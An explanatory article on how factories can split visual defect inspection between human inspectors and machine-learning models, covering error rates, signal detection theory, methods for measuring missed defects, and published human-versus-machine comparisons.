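# Dividing visual inspection between human inspectors and machine-learning models

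## Visual inspection and where a model enters it

Visual inspection means examining a product, part or structure for defects, mostly by eye. Manufacturers rely on it to keep faulty parts out of the next assembly, and maintenance crews use it to find damage in equipment already in service. Aircraft inspectors also feel, shake and listen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), based on a study the agency sponsored at Sandia National Laboratories, counts all of these as visual inspection. According to the report, over 80 percent of inspections on large transport aircraft were visual.

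Machine-learning models, which learn from example images instead of rules written by an engineer, can now do some of this work. How much they can do depends on the step, because an inspection is a series of different tasks.

### The steps of an inspection

Visual inspection starts with presenting the part, as when a worker picks it up, a conveyor carries it under a camera, or a mechanic opens a panel. The inspector then searches it for anything suspicious and decides whether anything found is a defect that calls for rejection. The next steps are acting on the decision (pass, scrap or rework) and recording it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) singles out search and decision as the most complex steps.

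Search is hard because the eye gathers information while it rests on a spot, and only from a small region around that spot, which researchers call the visual lobe. The chance of detecting a target falls to one half at the edge of the lobe. An inspector therefore covers a surface in patches, and a small crack between two patches goes unseen. Inspecting a larger area in the same time lowers the chance of detection.

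Decision is hard for a different reason. Defects vary in degree, but the inspector must either accept or reject the part. Blondheim (2021), in *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification*, gives the example of a casting whose specification allows pores up to 2.0 mm. A pore of 1.9 mm is acceptable and one of 2.1 mm is scrap, and the inspector has to tell them apart by eye.

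The FAA study measured the two steps separately. Researchers filmed twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines as they looked for cracks growing out from under rivet heads. They counted a pause in which an inspector moved the flashlight or leaned in for another view as the start of a decision. In the eleven usable recordings, inspectors located only 44 to 69 percent of the indications during search. Decisions varied far more between inspectors. Two made no decision errors, while another reported only 44 percent of the cracks found in their own search.

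### Misses, false alarms and a line of 10,000 parts

A *miss* is a defective part that an inspector or model judges good. A *false alarm* is a good part judged defective, and it becomes a *false reject* if the plant scraps or reworks it. An *escape* is a defective part that passes the whole inspection process, so a miss becomes an escape only if no later check catches it.

How much these errors matter depends on the *defect rate*, the share of parts arriving at inspection that are defective. Blondheim cites a median scrap rate of 8 percent in die casting. In mass production the rate can easily fall below 1 percent, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026). Some tightly controlled processes reach one defective part in a million, and See and colleagues note that looking for defects by eye is no longer effective at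 that rate.

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective. Unaided inspectors catch 80 of the defective parts and wrongly reject 2 percent of the 9,900 good ones, or 198. The reject bin then holds 278 parts, most of them good, and 20 defective parts a day escape unless a later check catches them.

These inspectors are right about 9,782 parts in 10,000, an accuracy of 97.8 percent. A rule that accepted every part unseen would be right 99 percent of the time. Blondheim makes the same point about a process with 5 percent scrap, where a model that passes everything is 95 percent accurate but catches no defects. Overall accuracy is close to useless when defects are rare, so the two error rates have to be reported separately.

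### Why one threshold trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of this kind of judgement. Suppose each part leaves an impression of a certain strength, from "looks fine" to "looks bad". Among good parts the impressions form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among defective parts they form a curve of the same width centred on a higher value, *d′*. The curves overlap, since some good parts look bad and some defective ones look fine. The inspector rejects whatever exceeds a threshold *c*. Then

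miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *x*. Raising *c* lowers false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The only way to reduce both is to raise *d′*, that is, to make defective parts look more different from good ones, for instance with better lighting or training.

For the example line, a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent imply a *d′* of about 2.9 and a threshold of about 2.05. Equally skilled inspectors with other thresholds would get these results:

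| Threshold *c* | Defective parts caught (of 100) | Missed | Good parts rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | 63 | 37 | 50 |
| 2.05 | 80 | 20 | 198 |
| 1.61 | 90 | 10 | about 530 |
| 1.25 | 95 | 5 | about 1,050 |

Catching 95 defective parts instead of 90 means rejecting about 520 more good parts every day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed defect, which the theory does not supply.

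The table also assumes that search finds every defect. In practice, the chance of catching a defect is roughly the chance that search finds it multiplied by the chance that the decision is then right, and a looser threshold improves only the second factor. According to the video analysis, for example, two of the FAA's better inspectors called every crack that their search had located. One caught 73 of the 117 cracks and made 40 false calls, while the other caught 69 and made 2. The FAA took such differences as a sign that inspectors were applying different decision criteria. The looser criterion helped very little here, because the only cracks these inspectors missed were those their search had not located.

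### How often people get it wrong

See and colleagues give the usual error rates as 20 to 30 percent for most inspection tasks and about 1 in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. The first figure goes back to Drury and Fox in 1975 and the second to Swain and Guttmann in 1983, so people still plan inspections around numbers based on the products and lighting of about half a century ago.

Later studies mostly fit the old range or show worse results. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), 82 inspectors in the US nuclear weapons enterprise examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80 percent that See cites, but also 35 percent of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors on the example line would catch five more defects and throw out 3,465 good parts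 a day. *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater* (Leach and Morris, 1998) reports an error rate of 47 percent for close visual inspection. For machined products, Blondheim gives a range of 50 to 80 percent of defective parts found, and he expects many plants to be at the low end because they skip the training that the high end requires.

An inspector who does well on one task may not do well on the next. When the FAA's inspectors moved on from rivets to small brackets inside a fuselage, they each found between 12 and 21 of the 24 cracked brackets, and their ranking was not significantly correlated with their ranking on the rivets.

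The example line's 80 percent is therefore a fair middle value, and its 2 percent false alarm rate is an assumption. Neither can replace a plant's own figures, which require a test on parts whose condition is known.

Accuracy figures on vendors' and trade pages deserve less trust than any of these because they seldom come with a traceable source. *Industrial manufacturing*, a trade page, puts human accuracy at 80 to 90 percent for high-volume work and cites a "consensus" among productivity studies without naming any. It also doesn't define "accuracy". Catching 80 percent of defects would be ordinary, but judging only 80 percent of all parts correctly would be far worse than accepting every part when defects are rare.

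### Two main kinds of model

A model gives each part, or each area of an image, a *score* for how likely a defect is, and a threshold turns the score into a *flag* or a verdict. The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to a model as it does to a person. The two main kinds of model differ in what they learn from.

A *supervised* detector learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective, often with the defect outlined. It can become very good at finding the kinds of defects in its training set. But it traditionally needs thousands of images, and a plant that makes few defective parts has few examples of defects to train it on. Any defect that inspectors wrongly labelled as good also trains the detector to pass similar defects.

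An *anomaly detector* learns mostly or only from good parts and scores how far a new part departs from them. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. One stores numerical descriptions of small patches from images of good parts, then compares each patch of a new part with the closest stored one. Another uses two networks, a teacher and a student, and treats a difference between their outputs as the sign of an anomaly. Neither needs defective parts for training, which suits a line with a 1 percent defect rate. Their weakness is that they measure how unusual a part looks rather than whether it is defective. A harmless reflection may score high, and an intact component in the wrong place may score low because every patch of it looks normal.

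Researchers usually rate these detectors by AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50. Wu and colleagues report 98.5 for PatchCore, a widely used patch-comparing detector, on MVTec AD, the field's best-known test set. The same method gets 80.0 on MVTec LOCO AD, which adds faults such as missing or misplaced components, and 72.0 on GoodsAD, a set of supermarket goods.

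The drop can be as steep on real factory parts. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, trained 19 anomaly detectors on good examples of a reflective metal part. They scored the detectors by macro F1, which balances defects caught against false alarms, averages the result over the good and defective classes, and has a maximum of 1. The best detector reached 0.771 when all the images were pooled. The images fell into three groups that differed in colour, and PatchCore scored 0.82 on two of them and 0.50 on the third. The third group's test set had only ten defective parts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but similar swings appeared throughout the results.

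Part of the gap arises because most benchmarks use real defects to set the threshold, as *FLASH* (2026) points out, and a plant may have none before it installs the detector. Public test images also capture little of how a production line changes over time, and *InCLAD* (2026) warns that benchmark progress does not guarantee readiness for deployment.

### Models that need a description or a few examples

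Newer models need few or no images of the plant's own parts because they build on networks trained on huge collections of captioned images. The best known of these networks, CLIP, was trained on 400 million captioned images. The user describes a good part and a defective one in words, and the model scores how well an image matches each description. Words alone tend to miss fine details specific to a product, according to *DriftAD* (2026), so many systems add a few reference images.

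*Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) tested two such models, Jev and Clef-Flash, on five manufacturing tasks. With two good and two defective reference images per task, Jev's accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 and Clef-Flash's from 0.71 to 0.99. The tests required more labelled images than these, however. In four of the tasks, an AI agent had first improved the written descriptions using 48 further images of each class, and adjusting the scores took another 17 to 25 of each. On missing pipe staples, the improved descriptions raised Clef-Flash's accuracy by 0.53.

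Half of the test images showed defects, which makes a model look better than it would on a line where one part in a hundred is defective. On 3D-printed extrusions, Jev caught 60 percent of defects and passed 90 percent of good images. At those rates, the example line would have 40 misses and 990 false alarms a day, worse than its inspectors on both counts. On metal pans, CLIP ranked defective images above good ones almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it caught only 28 percent of the defective images because its threshold was poorly set. The images also came from fairly stable conditions, so the models remain untested on months of changing light and worn equipment.

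General-purpose AI models are weaker inspectors still, at least in the versions tested so far. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MMVIAD*, showed people and models short videos of objects, some with cracks, holes or dents. Three experts detected defects with 91.2 percent accuracy, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 69.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 64.1 percent. About 65 percent of the clips in the full collection show a defect. If the test clips have the same mix, answering "defective" every time would score about as well as either model. Accuracy in naming the type of defect was 41.6 percent for Gemini and 77.8 percent for the experts. The videos were computer renderings, and newer models have appeared since, so the gap on a real production line today could be wider or narrower.

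### Four ways to divide the work

A plant with a usable model can give it the search, the decision or both, and for all parts or only some. Four arrangements cover most of what plants do or consider:

| Arrangement | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Nothing | Search every part and decide on it |
| The model flags and people decide | Searches every part and flags suspect areas | Give the verdict on every part, with the flags in view |
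| The model judges some parts alone | Accepts or rejects the parts whose scores are clear enough | Inspect the parts it passes on |
| The model judges all and people audit | Gives the verdict on every part | Re-inspect a sample to estimate the model's errors |

Szklarzewski and colleagues added a model to a real inspection workflow that people had previously carried out alone. Inspectors used to open each image in a viewer and log their verdict in a spreadsheet. Now the model marks suspect regions on a heat map, and inspectors accept, reject or redraw them and make the final decision. Experiments comparing the arrangements need separate treatment, because adding a model also changes how people inspect.

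When the model only flags, one threshold sets how many flags an inspector has to look at. When the model judges some parts alone, there are usually two thresholds. It accepts parts that score below the lower one, rejects those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to inspectors. A defective part that scores below the lower threshold is therefore accepted without a person looking at it, and becomes an escape unless a later check finds it.

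## Measuring how many defects an inspection misses

False alarms are easy to count because the rejected parts can be re-examined. On the example line, re-examining the day's 278 rejects would turn up 80 defective parts and 198 good ones. The 20 missed parts are mixed in with 9,702 good ones, and no record identifies them. A plant that relied only on its reject records would put its defect rate at 0.8 percent instead of 1 percent and would have no figure for misses.

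Some missed defects are found later. Blondheim points out that a pore inside a casting may be exposed only when machining cuts into it, and that weeks or months can pass before the foundry hears of it. Other missed defects never cause a failure that anyone traces back to them. The plant therefore has to measure its miss rate deliberately. It can then calculate the escape rate, as Trindade (2022) does, by multiplying the chance that the process makes a bad part by the chance that inspection misses it. On the example line, the escape rate is 0.2 percent of all parts.

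### Test sets with known defects

The most direct method is to give inspectors parts whose condition a test team already knows. The team mixes good and defective parts, marks them so that only the team can tell them apart, and has several inspectors judge each part more than once. It then calculates the miss rate and the false alarm rate from the inspectors' verdicts. Quality Training Portal, a training site, recommends at least 20 parts, two inspectors and two checks of each part per inspector.

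The repeated checks also show whether inspectors agree with themselves and with each other. Raw agreement is misleading when most parts are good. If two inspectors on the example line each rejected 278 parts at random, they would still agree on about 94.6 percent of parts, because both accept nearly everything. Quality Magazine therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

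Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The two random inspectors would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Inspectors can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because overlooking the same cracks counts as agreement.

In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), Jonas Aust and Dirk Pons showed 50 practitioners at an aircraft engine repair shop photographs of 26 blades, twice each and in random order. On average, people gave the same verdict both times on 82.5 percent of the blades. Twelve of the 50 had a kappa above 0.8 between their first and second verdicts, and six scored 0 or less. All 50 agreed on only four blades, but the rate of unanimous agreement depends heavily on the size of the panel. Aust and Pons report 65.4 percent for two people and 23.1 percent for ten.

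Their average accuracy of 67.7 percent is the share of blades that a person judged correctly both times. When a person gave the same blade two different verdicts, one was right, so about 76 percent of single judgements were right.

The same way of counting makes the misses look rarer than they were, because a miss counted only if the person accepted the defective blade both times. Aust and Pons applied limits that allow a miss rate of up to 5 percent and a false alarm rate of up to 25 percent, and 20 of the 50 people met them. One of those 20 changed their verdict on 13 of the 26 blades but had no recorded misses. A plant running its own test should count every judgement separately.

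The limits usually quoted in the car industry are at least 90 percent correct decisions, at most 2 percent misses and at most 5 percent false alarms. The example line's inspectors would have a miss rate ten times the limit. AIAG (2010), the US car industry's standards group, refers suppliers to their customer's representative for situations that its measurement manual does not cover. A supplier would do well to confirm the limits with the representative too before testing anyone.

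Test parts have to look like the parts inspectors normally see. For *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades*, Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021) photographed twelve used blades, eight of them defective, before and after cleaning. Fifty practitioners judged 86.8 percent of the clean images correctly and 66.8 percent of the dirty ones, and expertise made no significant difference to accuracy. A shop that tested people only on clean blades would overestimate its inspectors' accuracy when they first look at an engine, because the blades are still dirty then. GMP Navigator's industry guide to drug inspection (2025) includes a provision on qualifying inspectors under worst-case conditions. The test should also keep to the line's usual time per part, because See and colleagues note that too little time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms.

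Even a careful test includes only defects that somebody found. It will lack the ones that everybody overlooks, unless the team found them with a stronger method, such as X-raying parts or cutting them open.

### Seeded defects on the running line

Inspectors who know they are being tested may look harder than they do on an ordinary shift. To avoid this, a supervisor can seed the normal flow with defective parts that carry hidden markings, record which ones the inspectors reject, and retrieve the rest before they ship. If the example line seeds 10 parts a day for 30 days and inspectors catch 240 of the 300, the estimated miss rate is 20 percent, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points.

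Adding ten seeded defects a day raises the defect rate only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Adding a hundred a day would roughly double it, and inspectors might look harder because they encountered defects more often.

The estimate assumes that seeded defects are as hard to find as natural ones, but deliberately made defects may not be. Aust and colleagues criticise earlier work on composite panels for using hand-made defects and for imitating dirt with soot and coffee powder. Real rejects make better seeds, but inspectors have already caught them once, so they tend to be easier to find.

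If nobody retrieves a seeded defective part, the plant has caused an escape itself. Where that risk is unacceptable, a simulation in the workplace can approximate seeding. See and colleagues describe how Ann Speed's team studied airport baggage screeners using software that imitated the X-ray station and showed images of mock bags. The team set up its computers at real checkpoints to keep the usual noise and bustle. If inspectors already work from images, a plant can do something similar by inserting stored pictures of defective parts.

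### Two independent inspections

Capture-recapture doesn't require known defects. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose inspector A searches a batch and finds 60 defects. Inspector B searches the same batch without seeing A's results and finds 50, of which A also found 40. B's finds serve as a test of A, who caught 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. If A caught 80 percent of all the defects, and that came to 60, the batch holds 60 / 0.8 = 75. In general,

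*N* ≈ *n*_A × *n*_B / *m*

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers each inspector found and *m* is the number both found. Together A and B found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 defects, which leaves about five that neither saw. The estimated miss rates are 20 percent for A and 33 percent for B. With counts this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 70 to 81 defects.

For this to work, B has to see the parts A rejected as well as those A accepted. Someone also has to confirm every reported defect, because false alarms raised by only one inspector inflate the estimate.

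The harder condition to meet is independence, which requires that the defects A found be no easier for B to find than the ones A missed. In practice, inspectors all notice a deep scratch but may all miss a faint dent. Suppose the batch holds 100 defects, 25 of them so faint that neither inspector sees them. A and B could still find 60 and 50, with 40 in common, and the estimated total would still be 75. A's true miss rate would be 40 percent, twice the estimated 20 percent.

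The estimate falls short even if no defect is invisible. Take 50 easy defects that each inspector finds 90 percent of the time and 50 hard ones that each finds 30 percent of the time. On average each inspector finds 60 and both find 45, which gives an estimate of 80 instead of 100. If *a* and *b* are the two inspectors' chances of finding a particular defect, the estimate comes out near

*N* × mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) / [mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + cov(*a*, *b*)]

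The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive when both inspectors tend to struggle with the same defects. Here it is 0.09, which is enough to leave a fifth of the defects out of the estimate. If B instead concentrates on the areas that A skipped, the two find fewer of the same defects and the estimate is too high.

A model can replace inspector B, but it may well have trouble with the same defects. Aust and Pons found in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) that dents were among the hardest defects for both inspectors and image software. If inspectors can see the model's flags while they work, the two inspections are not independent, and the formula no longer applies.

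### Detection rates by defect size

A single miss rate depends on which defects are in the batch. Specialists in non-destructive testing, who look for flaws without damaging the part, often instead report a curve showing the probability of detection at each defect size. According to Aust and colleagues, this is the common way to report inspection results in aviation, where most of the work concerns cracks and dents in composite materials.

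To draw the curve, inspectors examine specimens with flaws of many known sizes, and an engineer fits an S-shaped line to the hits and misses. A common choice is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = α + β ln(*s*)

where *P* is the probability of detection, *s* is the size, and α and β come from the data. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90 percent of 2 mm cracks. The odds of detection then rise ninefold each time the size doubles, so the curve gives 10 percent at 0.5 mm and about 99 percent at 4 mm. These inspectors would miss half the defects on a line that produces 1 mm cracks and about 1 percent on a line that produces 4 mm cracks.

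Engineers often summarise the curve by the smallest flaw size at which they are 95 percent confident that inspectors will detect at least 90 percent of flaws. This size is more useful than an average detection rate if small cracks are harmless and large ones are not.

A defect's position, as well as its size, can affect how hard it is to see. In images taken inside an engine, Aust and Pons found that results were better for defects near the centre than in the corners. A curve from well-lit specimens on a bench may therefore overestimate the chance of finding the same crack in a dark corner.

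### The Knapp test for drug inspection

Makers of injectable drugs check vials for glass, fibres and other particles. They compare machines with human inspectors using the Knapp test, which is the basis for the acceptance criteria in the US Pharmacopeia's inspection guidance, according to PharmTech (2021). The test allows for the same vial passing one inspection and failing the next, which is why ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, describes visual inspection as always probabilistic.

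People first inspect every vial in a set many times. Vials that they reject at least 70 percent of the time make up the *reject zone*, and the average rejection rate in that zone is the inspectors' *reject zone efficiency*. The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly, and the test team averages its results over the vials in the human reject zone. The machine passes if its average is at least as high. An invented set of five vials shows how this works:

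| Vial | Rejected by people | Rejected by machine | Counts towards the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 85% | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | 75% | 65% | Yes |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | No |
| 5 | 10% | 80% | No |

The machine passes with 87 percent against 85. Rejecting vials 4 and 5 does not count toward its score, in line with the rules that A3P (2023), a pharmaceutical industry association, sets out. A machine that never rejected either vial would also pass, even if both contained glass. The test therefore shows whether a machine detects the defects people usually see at least as well as they do, but it does not measure how many defects both miss.

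Chance also makes the human inspectors' average detection rate in the reject zone slightly too high, which favours them in the comparison. If each vial gets ten human inspections, a vial with a true detection rate of 60 percent has a 38 percent chance of reaching the reject zone, and it gets there only when inspectors happen to detect its defect more often than that true rate. More inspections per vial reduce the effect, and a fresh round of human inspections after the zones are set removes it.

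### How many defective parts a test needs

An inspection that catches all *n* defective parts in a test may still have a miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* parts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| To show a miss rate below | Defective parts, all caught | Parts from a line with 1% defects |
|---|---|---|
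| 10% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

The example line makes 30,000 parts in three days, but it is hard to establish the true condition of all 30,000 by some better method. Without that step, the defective parts that inspectors missed are never counted. A collection of known defects is therefore very valuable. It is nearly essential for a process with one defective part in a million, which would have to make 300 million parts to produce 300 defective ones.

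One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the plant needs around 475 defective parts to show a rate below 1 percent. If a small test uses 20 parts, ten of them defective, and an inspector catches all ten, the result shows only that the miss rate is below about 26 percent, which is far above the car industry's 2 percent.

The defective parts also have to be different ones. Inspecting ten defective vials 30 times each gives good estimates of the detection rates for those ten vials but little information about the rate for an eleventh.

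### People and machines on the same parts

In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of checking vials at a hospital in Lyon. For manual inspection, technicians swirled each vial and examined it for five seconds against white and black backgrounds. In the semi-automated method, rollers spun the vial and the technician viewed it through a magnifying lens. The automated machine spun the vial, took 40 images and compared them to pick out moving objects.

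The comparison used 16 vials, half of them 50 mL and half 10 mL. Ten contained glass particles, stopper fragments or fibres, and six had no defect. Three technicians inspected every vial once by each of the first two methods, while the machine inspected every vial 30 times.

| Method | Defective vials accepted | Good vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 of 30 inspections | 0 of 18 |
| Semi-automated | 0 of 30 | 0 of 18 |
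| Automated, 50 mL vials | 23% of 150 | 22% of 90 |
| Automated, 10 mL vials | 95% of 150 | 42% of 90 |

The paper's formulas define a false negative as a good unit rejected, the reverse of the usual meaning, but its results table uses the term in the usual way, as the rates for individual vials show. The abstract gives the machine's detection rate as 28 percent, but that figure covers only fibres. Across all ten defective vials, the machine detected the defect 124 times out of 300, or 41 percent.

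The machine detected every glass particle and stopper fragment in the 50 mL vials but none in the 10 mL vials, though the particles were the same size. A detection curve based on particle size would not have shown this difference. The machine was also the slowest method, taking 8 minutes to inspect 24 vials, compared with 5 minutes for manual and 3 minutes for semi-automated inspection. It cost 88,000 euros, compared with 6,000 and 20,000 euros for the other equipment.

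The perfect human score needs some caution. No misses in 30 inspections would put the miss rate below about 10 percent if the inspections covered 30 different vials. But they covered only ten, each seen by three people who had trained on the same collection. The gap between people and machine is too wide for these limits to explain all of it. Still, it was measured with one machine and one set of vials, so it doesn't show how automated inspection performs in general.

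Aust and Pons compared the same group of 50 practitioners with three machines. The first, image-processing software, compared each blade's outline with that of an undamaged blade. The second, a commercial deep-learning prototype, assessed images from a borescope, a camera that reaches inside an assembled engine. The third, a 3D scanner, measured blades that the practitioners could hold and feel.

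| Test | People's score | Machine's score | Time per blade, people | Time per blade, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 blade photographs, image-processing software | 76.2% | 48.8% | 15 s | 0.2 s |
| 20 borescope images, deep-learning model | 63.8% | 47.4% | 21 s | 0.025 s |
| 26 physical blades, 3D scanner | 84.0% | 100% | 22 s | 55 s |

The scores are hard to interpret because the paper sometimes calls them accuracy and sometimes the share of defects detected. It reports both for the image-processing software, which caught 42.2 percent of defects, rejected 27.8 percent of good blades and was 48.8 percent accurate. Those figures imply that about 78 percent of the photographs showed a defect, so calling every blade defective would have been about 78 percent accurate, slightly higher than the people's score. On the example line, the software's error rates would produce about 58 misses and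 2,750 false rejects a day.

The borescope comparison may understate the model's performance, because the model judged single still images, whereas a real inspection would provide video. The model is also a prototype from 2022 or earlier. The scanner's perfect score comes from at most 26 defective blades, which at best shows that its miss rate is below about 11 percent. Aust and Pons did not test how deposits on the blades would affect the scanner. Its 55-second scan time excludes setup, which can take up to four times as long as the scan.

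Each of the three machines repeated its verdict when it judged a blade twice, while people did so 82.5 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of consistency for the two image-based systems, because they received the identical pictures again. The vial machine in Lyon took new pictures on each pass, and it missed one particular fibre-contaminated vial in 43 percent of passes. To measure a model's consistency, a plant has to present and photograph the part again each time.

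## Choosing who searches and who decides

In the comparisons in Lyon and at the engine repair shop, machines and people each did the whole inspection separately. A plant can also divide the steps of an inspection between them, for example by giving the search to a model and leaving the decision to inspectors. Whether that helps depends on which step each of them does badly.

See and colleagues describe a mathematical model that predicts inspection results well by treating search and decision as separate steps, one after the other. Across 11 data sets, its predictions correlated with the observed hits and false alarms at above 0.8 in all but one case.

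### The possible designs

Human factors specialists call this choice *function allocation*. *Automation*, a chapter in a guide to aviation maintenance, recommends listing everything the system must do and then assigning each function to a person, a machine or both. It advises against automating everything possible and leaving people the rest.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In an inspection, these correspond roughly to taking the images, searching them, giving the verdict and removing the part. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. At the decision stage, a model might suggest a verdict, reject a part unless an inspector objects, or reject it without human input.

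For search and decision, the combinations most likely to be useful are these:

| Who searches | Who decides | What happens on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Inspectors look over every part and judge what they find |
| Model | Person | Inspectors see only flagged parts and confirm or dismiss each flag |
| Both | Person | Inspectors judge the flags and also search the unflagged parts |
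| Person | Model | An inspector finds a pore, and software measures whether it exceeds the limit |
| Model | Model | The line rejects every flagged part |
| Both | Both | Inspectors and model each search and judge, and a rule settles disagreements |

A plant that says "the model flags and people decide" could mean two different jobs. In *review-only* inspection, people look only at the flagged parts, so they never see a defect that the model failed to flag. In *full double inspection*, they also search the unflagged parts.

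### Experiments with earlier machines

*Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (Drury and Sinclair, 1983) is a major source of the idea that machines should search and people should decide. Inspectors, and then a prototype machine, examined the same 162 metal cylinders. For each of four types of fault, the researchers plotted the machine's receiver operating characteristic, a curve showing the share of defects it catches at each false alarm rate as its threshold changes. They then compared each inspector's results with these curves. An inspector whose result lies above a curve catches more defects than the machine could at the same false alarm rate, so a greater willingness to reject parts cannot explain the difference.

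The inspectors did significantly better. The machine could find most of the faults, but it was less consistent than the inspectors at sorting them into acceptable and rejectable ones.

Pesante, Williges and Woldstad (2001), in *The Effects of Multitasking on Quality Inspection in Advanced Manufacturing Systems*, cite this experiment as showing that having a machine search and a person decide works better than using either alone. That seems to overstate the result, because the experiment compared people with a machine and its abstract reports no trial of the two together. The case for combining them is an inference from their different strengths.

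According to See and colleagues, Hou, Lin and Drury (1993) found that people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any one of them alone. In *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998) found that a hybrid method took substantially less time than manual inspection and led to fewer errors, but they cautioned that a plant would have to weigh the costs.

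Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of best system performance*, compared people working alone, computer search with human decision, and a system in which people and the computer shared both search and decision. The shared system performed best. This goes against the simple reading of the 1983 results, that people should leave the search to the machine. A plausible explanation is that people who still search can catch some of what the computer misses.

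The abstract gives the ranking but not the margins, which a plant would need to judge whether the extra searching is worth paying for. The ranking may also depend on how the comparison was run. *A visual inspection simulator for hybrid environments* (Jiang, Bingham and colleagues, 2002) describes software that could run a circuit-board inspection in human, automated or hybrid mode. If the 2003 comparison used this software, the researchers probably chose the computer's error rates, and a real detector could change the ranking.

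Sharing both steps is also harder for the inspectors. Chi and Drury (2001), in *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, gave ten people a task that combined search and decision. The participants adjusted their thresholds sensibly when the costs and the chance of a defect changed, but they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan or rejecting everything they had found. Chi and Drury concluded that people who do both steps need training or job aids to do them optimally.

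None of these experiments used a present-day detector, and the finding most likely to be out of date is that machines are poor at the decision. A supervised detector can learn to tell acceptable from rejectable using thousands of past verdicts. When the limit is a measurement, a machine may already decide more accurately than a person, as the 3D scanner did on Aust and Pons's 26 blades. A plant also can't assume that machines are good at search. The vial machine in Lyon missed most of the defects that technicians saw every time.

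The lesson from 1983 that still applies is to measure search and decision separately, for both people and the model, on the plant's own parts. The 2004 review *Theoretical issues in the design of visual inspection systems* still described the practical division of work as an unsolved problem, particularly where it has to change in real time.

### Reviewing the flags or searching everything

Suppose the example line installs a model that flags 95 of the 100 defective parts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. That makes 590 flagged parts a day. Suppose also that inspectors confirm 90 percent of the true flags and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the false ones. The number of defective parts caught is

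*D* × [*f* × *k* + (1 − *f*) × *u*]

where *D* is the number of defective parts, *f* the share of them that the model flags, *k* the share of true flags that inspectors confirm, and *u* the share of unflagged defects that inspectors find for themselves. In review-only inspection, *u* is zero.

| Design | Parts people look at | Defective parts caught | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10,000 | 80 | 198 |
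| Review-only | 590 | 85.5 | about 50 |
| Full double inspection, people search as well as they did unaided | 10,000 | 89.5 | about 238 |
| Full double inspection, people find one in five unflagged defects | 10,000 | 86.5 | 50 to 238 |
| Reject every flagged part | 0 | 95 | 495 |

Review-only inspection catches 5.5 more of every 100 defective parts than people alone and cuts the number of parts they look at by 94 percent. It works because the model does the searching. If inspectors correctly judge 90 percent of the defects they look at but catch only 80 percent overall, they must be finding about 89 percent when they search themselves, compared with 95 percent for the model.

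Review-only inspection therefore catches fewer defects than inspection without a model if the model flags fewer than 89 of the 100 defective parts. With a model that flags 70, people would confirm 63 and never see the 30 it missed.

Searching the unflagged parts as well finds four more defects, but inspectors have to look over 9,410 parts to find them. That takes about 13 hours at five seconds a part, and at their usual 2 percent false alarm rate they reject another 188 good parts. If they find only one in five of the unflagged defects, perhaps because they are less attentive after the model's first pass, the same 13 hours yield one extra defect. *Automation* makes the general point that keeping manual work alongside automated work can leave people with more to do than before.

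Inspectors probably would not search the unflagged parts as well as they did unaided. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, which models ways of combining two inspectors, describes a *fault rate effect*, in which detection gets worse at each successive stage of inspection. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) applies the same limit to pairing people with machines. On the example line, about one in six flagged parts is defective, compared with one in 1,882 unflagged parts.

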